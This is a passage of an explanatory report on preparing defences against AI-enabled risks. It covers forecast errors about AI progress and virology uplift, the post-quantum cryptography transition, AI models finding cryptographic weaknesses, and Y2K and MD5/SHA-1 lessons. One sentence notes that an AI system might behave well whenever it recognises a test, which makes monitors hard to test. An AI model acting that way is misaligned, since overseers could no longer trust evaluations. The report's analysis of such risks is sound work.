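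Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. Suppose two problems are equally important and equally easy to make progress on, but 100 people work on one and 10,000 on the other. One more person adds 1 per cent to the first workforce and 0.01 per cent to the second. If each extra per cent does the same amount of good on either problem, that person does 100 times as much good on the neglected one.

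80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* applies similar reasoning to AI as a whole and estimates that only a few thousand people work on its most important challenges. However, adding people to a neglected problem does not always help. Few people may be working on it because those who looked into it found nothing useful to do, and one extra researcher achieves little if a project needs fifty to get started.

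Todd's list is closer than the Delphi ranking to what a funder needs, because it names things a funder can buy, such as wastewater sequencing, rather than outcomes such as "less power centralisation". But it rests on weaker evidence. Todd based it on points of agreement among the people he most respects in the field, gives no estimates of cost or effect, and includes improving the list as his eleventh priority.

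The Singapore Consensus identifies the most urgent research within each policy area. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes, contributed to it after a meeting in May 2026. For cyberattacks, they want harder tests of what models can do and tools that help defenders patch faster. For biology, they want studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker in practice, and worldwide screening of DNA orders. For AI-generated images of child abuse, they judged that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. This suggests that money for rollout would do more good there than money for research. The Delphi survey doesn't include this kind of judgement about what can be done.

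The Singapore contributors did not rank the areas, so a funder cannot use their list to divide a budget between work on hacking and work on pathogens. They also focused on subjects where competing companies and countries benefit from cooperating. This focus made agreement easier, but it may have excluded some useful but contentious work.

Engineered pathogens appear on all three lists, which is some reason to take them seriously. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the lists were independent, but at least ten people contributed to both the Delphi study and the Singapore Consensus.

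### How fast AI improved, compared with forecasts

All these lists depend on guesses about what AI will soon be able to do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of such guesses, including his own. *Superforecasters* (people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

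Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical of rapid AI progress. The first four rows of the table come from Todd's article, and the last two from Epoch AI's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
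|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
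| Cybench, a hacking test | 62% by the end of 2025 (median) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test | 88% by the end of 2025 (median) | 81% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

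Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so low scores make a capability look further away than it is.

Epoch AI's forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the five tests in the survey, and slightly overestimated progress on software repair. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment so far, but he chose which forecasts to score, so his article is not a neutral sample. The Epoch AI forecasters also underestimated AI in two areas that matter for preparing defences. They were 20 points too low on hacking, and they gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for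 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did.

Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tests because these would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were therefore partly about what companies would announce, which a planner should keep separate from what models can do.

### A dangerous capability that arrived early

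The clearest comparison between a predicted date and the real one comes from virology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

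A health agency that trusted the typical forecast and planned to finish its defences by the end of 2029 would have had them ready more than four years after this capability appeared. Many defences take less time than that to build and install.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about whether AI could help a beginner make a virus, which is different from matching virologists on a written test. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in research. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The rest had only the internet.

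Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 superforecasters and specialists before the results came in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
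| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI did not measurably help. Of roughly 77 people in each group, about five succeeded without AI and about four with it, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The models are also more than a year old. Even so, nearly everyone expected far more. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner.

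Together, these results suggest that AI passes difficult tests sooner than people expect, but that the models that pass help untrained attackers less than people expect. If so, defenders may still have some time to install a defence after a worrying test result, but it would be too late to start designing one that takes years.

### Forecasts of the catastrophe itself

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but comparing them gives some idea of how uncertain they are. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent once AI matched the virologists. At the higher rate, the chance over five years is about 7 per cent. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent over a similar period,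 although their threshold for deaths was ten times higher.

These figures need not conflict, because the Delphi category also includes hacking, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion without killing anyone would count. The Delphi experts did not have to specify which kind of harm they had in mind, so city officials can't tell from the 21 per cent figure whether to buy masks or backup servers.

The Delphi experts may also be too pessimistic. Specialists tend to give higher chances of extreme events than superforecasters do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers the superforecasters' lower estimates for three reasons. People who gave lower estimates were better at predicting what other forecasters would say, people who gave high ones showed signs of a bias towards pessimism, and the little evidence on track records also supports the lower estimates.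 The superforecasters did better on Active Site's trial too, but Todd found them among the worst at predicting AI progress. It would be sensible to rely on them more for estimates of how often rare disasters happen, and less for estimates of when the next AI capability will arrive.

Forecasters of every kind also tend to be overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 per cent certain would contain the answers to questions about AI in the next few years. On how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall within more than half of them.

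AI systems may soon make forecasts much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters did better than the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin too small to rule out luck.

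Choosing a defence, however, requires *conditional* forecasts, such as how much the chance of an epidemic would fall if every DNA supplier screened its orders. Alexander says AI forecasters have yet to prove they can make these. Such forecasts are hard to score, whether humans or AIs make them, because suppliers will either screen or not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

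The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts some questions of this kind. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if models were closed and resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. These estimates are still opinion, but they come much closer than a severity ranking to justifying funding for a particular measure.

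### When to start, given these errors

Even a perfect forecast gives a misleading deadline if a planner uses only its midpoint. Suppose a defence would take two years to build and install, and forecasters think there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous capability will be widely available within four years and a 20 per cent chance that it will be within two. An agency that aims to finish by the four-year mark can wait two years before starting, but it will then have a 50 per cent chance of being late. Starting today would reduce that chance to 20 per cent.

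The record suggests that early arrival is more likely than forecasters say, partly because they have recently underestimated the pace of progress and partly because their ranges are too narrow. They erred in this direction for eighteen months but may not continue to, since people correct themselves. Todd found that his own forecasts improved once he accepted the faster trend. It would therefore be safer to widen the range of dates and plan for its early end than to subtract four years from every date. Planners could also revise their plans when models pass tests sooner than expected.

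Faster progress on tests has not always meant more danger, so how much to spend early is a separate question. After seeing the laboratory results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. An expensive vaccine against one particular AI-designed virus would be hard to justify at such a low probability. Early design work, small trials and agreements with suppliers cost much less, and they shorten the time an agency needs to respond if the next laboratory trial suggests a higher risk.

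## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Cryptographers have spent decades preparing for a machine that does not yet exist. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Researchers have since designed replacements, called *post-quantum cryptography*, spent years publicly trying to break them, and begun to install them. The replacements became urgent for another reason in December 2026, when two AI companies disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in some of the old encryption.

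### What Shor's algorithm would break

Public-key encryption lets a browser and a website agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. It also lets a website or a software company sign its messages so that others can check who sent them. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on two large prime numbers that are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. In RSA-2048, a typical version, the product has about 617 digits.

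Shor's algorithm finds the primes by looking for a repeating pattern. Suppose the product is 15 and the algorithm starts with another number, such as 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7, 4, 13, 1 again, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 7 to the power of 2, half the pattern's length, gives 49, whose neighbours are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5. These are the two primes. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.) For a 617-digit product, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process a huge number of powers together and make them interfere, like waves, so that the length of the pattern stands out.

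A quantum computer would need far fewer operations than an ordinary computer to break RSA-2048 encryption. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best known attack with ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations, a number with 34 digits. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) starts from an estimate of 2.7 billion basic quantum operations. It sets out the quantum attack in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of the proof.

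The algorithm also works against elliptic-curve methods, which use shorter keys and secure much of the web. It does not work against AES, the standard method for encrypting data once both sides share a key. The best known quantum attack on the 128-bit version of AES would need about 2⁶⁴ sequential steps.

### Why recorded data is already exposed

Mosca's inequality counts the years that data must stay secret because eavesdroppers can record it now and read it later, which security specialists call *harvest now, decrypt later*. Nobody can protect data after it has been recorded, and *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

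Signatures are less urgent to replace than key exchange, because a forger needs a quantum computer by the time somebody checks the signature. Forging a 2026 website login in 2040 would achieve nothing. The exception is equipment that is hard to update. A satellite launched today with a fixed RSA key for checking its software would accept forged updates from anyone who could break that key in 2040.

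### A contest open to attackers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for candidate replacements in 2016. Teams submitted 82 designs, of which 69 met the entry requirements, and published them in full so that anyone could try to break them. In each round, NIST dropped designs that failed or were too slow, leaving 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020. It chose four in July 2022 and published standards for three of them on 13 August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery and nearly eight years after it asked for candidates.

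In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a second method of key exchange, preferring it to BIKE and the much older Classic McEliece, according to NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*. SecurityWeek reported that the final HQC standard was planned for 2027. Falcon, the fourth method NIST chose in 2022, was still "in development" in June 2026, according to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a page the agency keeps up to date.

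| Method | Use | Mathematics | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Key exchange | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| ML-DSA | Signatures | Lattices | Standard since August 2024 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | Standard since August 2024 |
| Falcon | Signatures | Lattices | In development in June 2026 |
| HQC | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | Final standard planned for 2027 |

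A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. With only an awkward description of the grid, it is very hard to find the grid point closest to a given spot. *Hash functions* scramble data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. *Error-correcting codes*, which engineers use to repair garbled transmissions, can also encrypt a message if the sender adds errors that only the holder of a secret can remove.

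### What public testing caught

Rainbow, a signature method from 2005, hid its secret in a system of quadratic equations. By 2022 it was one of three finalists for signatures. That February the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

SIKE used maps between elliptic curves, a 2011 idea that was popular for its small keys. NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round on 5 July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997. Specialists had studied the method for eleven years without seeing that the theorem applied to it.

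HAWK was a candidate in a second contest, which NIST opened in 2022 to find more signature methods. Many cryptographers saw it as a successor to Falcon, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their method the next day.

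The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the number of steps to its square root. No bank or website had to change anything, because none was using HAWK. Dao (2026), a human reviewer, found a smaller fault in the same design. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* showed that HAWK lacked some extra protections that its specification claimed, partly because its software hardly checked whether a public key was valid.

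These failures are the best evidence that the contest worked, but they also show that going unbroken for years is only weak evidence that a scheme is secure. Rainbow went unbroken for 17 years, yet anyone who had rushed to install it in 2018 would have had to replace it four years later.

### Different mathematics, and two locks

One reason to keep several candidates is that a single discovery can break every method that relies on the same mathematical problem. Suppose each of two methods has a 10 per cent chance of failing over the next twenty years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. If both methods rely on the same problem, that chance may be close to 10 per cent. SIKE's failure did not affect ML-KEM, which does not use maps between curves. HAWK and ML-DSA both use lattices, but HAWK's failure did not break ML-DSA because they rely on different lattice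 problems.

NIST has few backups for lattice-based methods, despite the five rows in the table. ML-KEM, which is lattice-based, is the only finished standard for key exchange, so a serious advance in attacks on lattices would leave users with no standardised alternative until HQC is ready. For signatures, they could switch to SLH-DSA, but its smallest signatures take up 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method.

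A backup method also protects nobody until it is in use. Engineers partly address this with *hybrid* key exchange, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, tested SIKE this way on real connections. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the older elliptic-curve method still protected the data those users had sent.

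### The shrinking quantum computer

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to run Shor's algorithm have fallen quickly. Size is usually measured in *physical qubits*, the computer's hardware units. Physical qubits make so many errors that one reliable *logical qubit* requires many of them. The table gives estimates for RSA-2048.

| Published | Assumed hardware | Physical qubits | Running time |
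|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting circuits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Superconducting circuits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Early 2026 | Superconducting circuits with many more connections | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| March 2026 | Individual atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | "Cat" qubits, which suppress one type of error | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

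The October figure comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), and the figure for atoms comes from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). The 10,000 in the second title refers to the smallest design for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve, which is easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA-2048.

The estimated number of qubits falls almost 900-fold from the first row to the last, but the rows assume different machines. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares only estimates with similar hardware assumptions, and warns that a small machine with very demanding parts may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. On the same kind of hardware, the number still fell about 20-fold in the six years from 2019 to 2025.

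Most of this progress came from better algorithms and error correction, and none of it required building a bigger machine. A planner who tracked only the size of existing quantum computers would have missed it. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft now warn a machine able to break public-key encryption could arrive within five years. In April 2026, Cloudflare moved its target for full post-quantum security to 2029 because of new research on how to build such a machine.

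### The dates for retiring the old methods

Governments have also brought their dates forward. In 2022 the American government aimed to finish by 2035. An executive order of June 2026 brought that deadline forward by four to five years for the most important federal systems, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) then set out NIST's final plan in October.

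| Date | American requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New equipment for national security systems supports the NSA's post-quantum list |
| 31 December 2030 | High-value and high-impact federal systems use post-quantum key exchange |
| After 2030 | NIST "deprecates" RSA and elliptic curves: agencies may use them only at their own risk |
| 31 December 2031 | High-value and high-impact federal systems use post-quantum signatures |
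| After 2035 | NIST forbids the old public-key methods under its standards |

The final plan is stricter than the November 2024 draft. The draft's schedule for signatures, which the energy standards body NAESB reproduced, deprecated only the weaker key sizes after 2030. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that the final plan deprecates every approved key size after 2030. Coker reports that Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan have set milestones between 2028 and 2030 for their critical government systems.

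### How much of the world has switched

The web has adopted post-quantum encryption fastest. In the last week of October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that most of the traffic it handled from human users had post-quantum encryption, and by March 2026 the share was over 60 per cent. Few of those users did anything themselves, because browser makers and large hosting companies changed the software at each end of the connection and automatic updates installed it. However, the figure covers only the connection between a user and Cloudflare. The connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server may still use the old methods, and Cloudflare has had to probe its customers' servers to find out which ones support post-quantum encryption.

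Adoption of post-quantum signatures is well behind that of post-quantum key exchange. The smallest type of ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as many as the elliptic-curve signature it replaces, and a browser checks several signatures each time it connects to a site. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238* lists an early use, in a service that checks the signed records that turn website names into addresses. But Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, finds ML-DSA "nowhere near as available" as hybrid key exchange. A signature system is safe only once nobody accepts the old kind, because a forger will use the weakest method still accepted.

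Hardware takes even longer to replace. The identity cards of American federal employees need new specifications before anyone can make post-quantum ones, and in June 2026 NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes for Personal Identity Verification* (2026) was an initial working draft. Laptops and servers have security chips that hold secret keys so that malicious software can't copy them. According to *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), most of these chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and one elliptic curve, P-256. Their owners may have to replace the chips or move the keys into ordinary storage, where they are easier to steal.

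### A different attacker arrives first

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them, and NIST (2026) says it remains confident in those standards.

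The two companies have not published the attacks, so engineers have had to guess which methods are in danger. Valsorda notes that the NSA told operators to look for P-256 and similar 256-bit curves but did not mention RSA. He concludes that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred larger curves in its earlier guidance. Garrett leans towards Valsorda's view because Chrome will soon stop trusting P-256 in the certificates used to sign other certificates, but will keep trusting RSA-2048 there. Cryptographers previously rated P-256 as the stronger of the two.

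How dangerous this is depends on what an attack costs. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that American agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". Because the details of the attack are secret, Garrett can't tell whether to move his keys out of his old security chips. Extracting a key from one of these chips costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars, so he should move his keys only if breaking P-256 costs less than that. Publishing the details would help him decide, but it would also help anyone who wanted to carry out the attack.

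Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They can do so only because NIST asked for candidates without waiting for a working quantum computer, so standardised and well-tested replacements already exist. The early switch in browsers has probably helped too, since anyone who recorded that traffic still has to break ML-KEM even if the elliptic-curve half of the hybrid proves weak. But that half now offers little protection against a flaw in ML-KEM, which makes a second method such as HQC more valuable than it was in November.

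A defence against one threat worked against another partly by luck. The hidden weakness could have been in lattice methods instead, and the same AI models are now searching those methods for weaknesses. It also helped that NIST had required every candidate to resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones, and that people had spent years attacking the candidates with both in mind.

### How far AI risks resemble this one

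Cryptographers had an exact description of the attack, Shor's algorithm. They knew which methods it breaks, which it doesn't and roughly how many operations it takes, so they could say what a replacement had to withstand. A few AI risks are specified almost as well. For example, translating old C programs into Rust removes most of the memory errors that AI models could exploit, regardless of the model. An AI-assisted biological attack is less well specified. Planners can list the stages, but they don't know which pathogen somebody would choose or how much the model would help. For loss of control, there is no agreed account of what the system would do, so planners have no fixed list of what a defence has to stop.

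Many AI defences can be tested, but seldom as freely as SIKE. Anyone could attack that cipher and publish the result without harming users, because it was not in use. A security team can attack a copy of a water company's network, and an inspector can place a disguised order with a DNA supplier to see whether it gets through. If the order does get through, publishing how it was disguised would help real attackers. A monitor meant to catch a misbehaving AI system is harder to test, since the system may behave well whenever it recognises a test.

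AI risks most clearly lack the long warning that cryptographers had. They had 22 years between Shor's discovery and NIST's call, then nearly eight more in which to let weak candidates fail. Most of the experts who expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030 were proved wrong within months. Encryption has just lost much of its warning time in the same way, through an unexpected discovery made while plans to replace it still ran to 2029 or 2035.

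A shorter contest would have given NIST less time to find out about Rainbow's flaws, and SIKE might have become a standard. Defenders with an adaptation buffer of a year or two face this trade-off between speed and testing from the start. The hybrid method is what they can most readily copy from this history. They can install the new protection early and keep the old one running beside it until the new one has survived enough attacks. This works when the two can run together and the old one still does some good. Backup power for a hospital meets both conditions, but a new automatic controller for a city's pumps may not if engineers have to remove the manual controls to fit it.

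## Four earlier cases from cybersecurity

Nobody will know for years whether the early start on post-quantum encryption was worthwhile. Four earlier efforts are old enough to judge: the repair of the year 2000 bug, the retirement of two weak hash functions, the Windows patch that could have stopped the WannaCry attack, and Android's move to safer programming languages.

### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved storage by writing years with two digits, so that 68 meant 1968 and 00 would mean 1900. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls an insurer that sent renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900. Clocks in many personal computers and industrial controllers had similar limits. Engineers worried most that a huge number of systems might fail at once.

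Ross Anderson (1999) writes in *The Millennium Bug* that computer science students at Cambridge had heard about the bug since the mid-1970s. In 1986 he worked at a bank that was installing new accounting software. When his boss pointed out that the software would start to fail in 1999, managers replied angrily that the board had already approved it. The boss resigned, and the bank later had to spend a fortune on repairs. Most governments took up the problem only in the second half of the 1990s.

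Engineers listed every system they had, tested what they could, and replaced or repaired the faulty ones. The thorough repair was to rewrite every date with a four-digit year. A cheaper one, called windowing, made the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999, which put off the problem until 2020. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

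Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Thomas lists reports of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, rejected credit cards, and a video shop that charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst British case, which took longer to notice, software in nine hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

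### Had the repairs prevented a disaster?

The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that the spending had been necessary. The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of it was wasted. He would have repaired the few critical systems that have to run continuously and fixed the rest only when they failed, a policy known as "fix on failure". He points to surveys taken before 1 January 2000, in which over 70 per cent of companies said they had already had year 2000 faults, though hardly any of their customers had noticed.

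His main evidence is that countries with much smaller programmes did about as well. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and British and American organisations warned travellers to stay away, but nothing serious happened there. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the market research company IDC had also looked at countries that had done little, and had concluded that hype cost the world $70 billion. That is about a fifth of the $320 billion IDC thought the world had spent, so IDC, though also critical, put the waste far lower than Quiggin did.

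Italy did spend money preparing for Y2K, so it is a less clear comparison than it first appears. Thomas quotes IDC's spending estimates for 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, divided these estimates by each country's number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much the country depended on computers.

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Spending per telephone line |
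|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | $38 |

These figures, which show Italy making half the American effort, leave out earlier years. IDC put total American spending at $134 billion. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the American effort was about eight times Italy's.

Countries that started late also benefited from the work of those that started early. In 1996 consultants charged $1 to $2 to repair each line of code and expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents because programmers wrote tools that automated most of the repairs. Suppliers that had corrected their products for American customers could sell the same products in Italy. The Senate committee adds that many organisations abroad simply set their clocks back, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff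 on duty over the New Year.

Some failures also went unreported. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had declared no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said people overseas had been too embarrassed to talk about them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could keep quiet about a small failure, such as a broken payroll program, but they could not have hidden one as large as a national power cut.

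Quiggin has good answers to some of these points. He asks why Australia didn't borrow everyone else's repairs, if late starters could. Not every country could have done this, since somebody had to write the tools. He also notes that small businesses in English-speaking countries often did nothing and had few problems when they reopened in January. This is a better comparison than Italy because these firms used the same technology as their better-prepared neighbours.

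Anderson's audit of Cambridge University is better still, because he published it on 11 December 1999, before anyone knew the outcome. The university had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treated patients, ran particle accelerators and housed students. The audit found plenty of faults, but none that would have seriously harmed the university if ignored until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, somebody could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that the average small business owner who had done nothing was "acting quite rationally".

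Even so, the makers of Cambridge's most expensive equipment had already sent patches for it. Anderson also still thought a large bank might fail, because he knew of systems that a bank could not trade without. In tests elsewhere, the reactor at a Swedish nuclear plant shut down after the plant set its clocks forward, and the security system at a Chrysler factory locked everyone in or out.

On balance, repairing large central systems was probably worth the money, but much of the checking of small firms and minor devices was not. Late in 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, to fail, but a year later tests suggested that 0.001 per cent would. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date faults in about three. Testing a sample of such devices first could have saved an agency a great deal of work.

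### Why successful preparation looks like waste

If a defence works, nothing happens, and nothing also happens if the threat was never real. Suppose a planner in 1998 thought there was an even chance that the bug could cause a disaster, and that repairs would prevent it 95 times out of 100. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) After a quiet New Year, the planner should put the chance that the danger had been real at

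(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 49 per cent,

almost exactly where it started. A quiet New Year in a country that made no repairs is much more informative. If a real danger would have spared such a country only one time in five, the estimate falls to 17 per cent. This is why the argument over Italy matters so much, and why it matters that Italy did some of the work.

People rarely reason this way afterwards. In a study of the Air Force's experience, the US National Academies found surprisingly little analysis of Y2K after January 2000, and thought the lack of catastrophe had led many people to dismiss it as a hoax. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on preparations, and Quiggin found that the government's only account of the results was a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits.

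Before the date, however, managers had an incentive to overspend. A manager who argued for fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for the savings, but a lot of blame and perhaps a lawsuit if anything broke. A manager who overspent could always say the spending had worked. Quiggin thinks this explains why the panic was worst in English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily. The same incentives could make an organisation buy too many defences against a widely publicised AI risk and then abandon useful ones after a few years without an incident.

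Engineers can reduce the problem by listing the faults they find and noting what each would have done if left unfixed. Such a list is evidence of harm prevented, even when the public sees nothing. Cambridge kept one, and it showed that most of the effort there had achieved little.

### MD5 and SHA-1

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. When a company signs a software update, it signs the fingerprint, and each customer's computer recalculates the fingerprint to check that it matches. The method is safe only while nobody can produce a *collision*, two different files with the same fingerprint. An attacker who can produce one might get a harmless file signed and then attach the signature to a malicious one.

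The cryptographer Ron Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, and for years it was the usual choice of hash function. Researchers soon found flaws in its inner workings, and in 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first full collisions. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, explain that this caused less alarm than it might have because the two colliding files could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data, so it was hard to see how a criminal would use them. A stronger attack removed this limit, and in 2009 a team that included Stevens used it to forge a certificate that would have let them vouch for any website.

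Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008, but it overlooked one service, which issued licences for remote access to Windows servers. In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in Iran. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to obtain a valid Microsoft signature, and Flame spread by posing as a Windows security update. Fillinger and Stevens estimate that each collision attempt took about 40,000 hours of processor time, or three days on 560 cores, which a university could afford.

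SHA-1, an American government standard from 1995, came next. Cryptographers announced a serious theoretical attack in 2005. A year later NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use the newer SHA-2 family for them after 2010. It repeated the advice in 2012 and 2015. In February 2017 Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues demonstrated the attack in *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017). They made two PDF files with different contents but the same fingerprint, using 2⁶³ SHA-1 calculations, more than 100,000 times fewer than random trials would need. CWI (2017), the Dutch institute where Stevens works, said the industry's withdrawal of SHA-1 had "proved to be too slow".

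| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First serious attack on the full function | 2004 | 2005, in theory |
| Practical demonstration | 2004; forged certificate in 2009 | 2017 |
| Known use by attackers | Flame, found in 2012 | None known |
| Still in use | Network logins in 2024 | Git's default in September 2026 |

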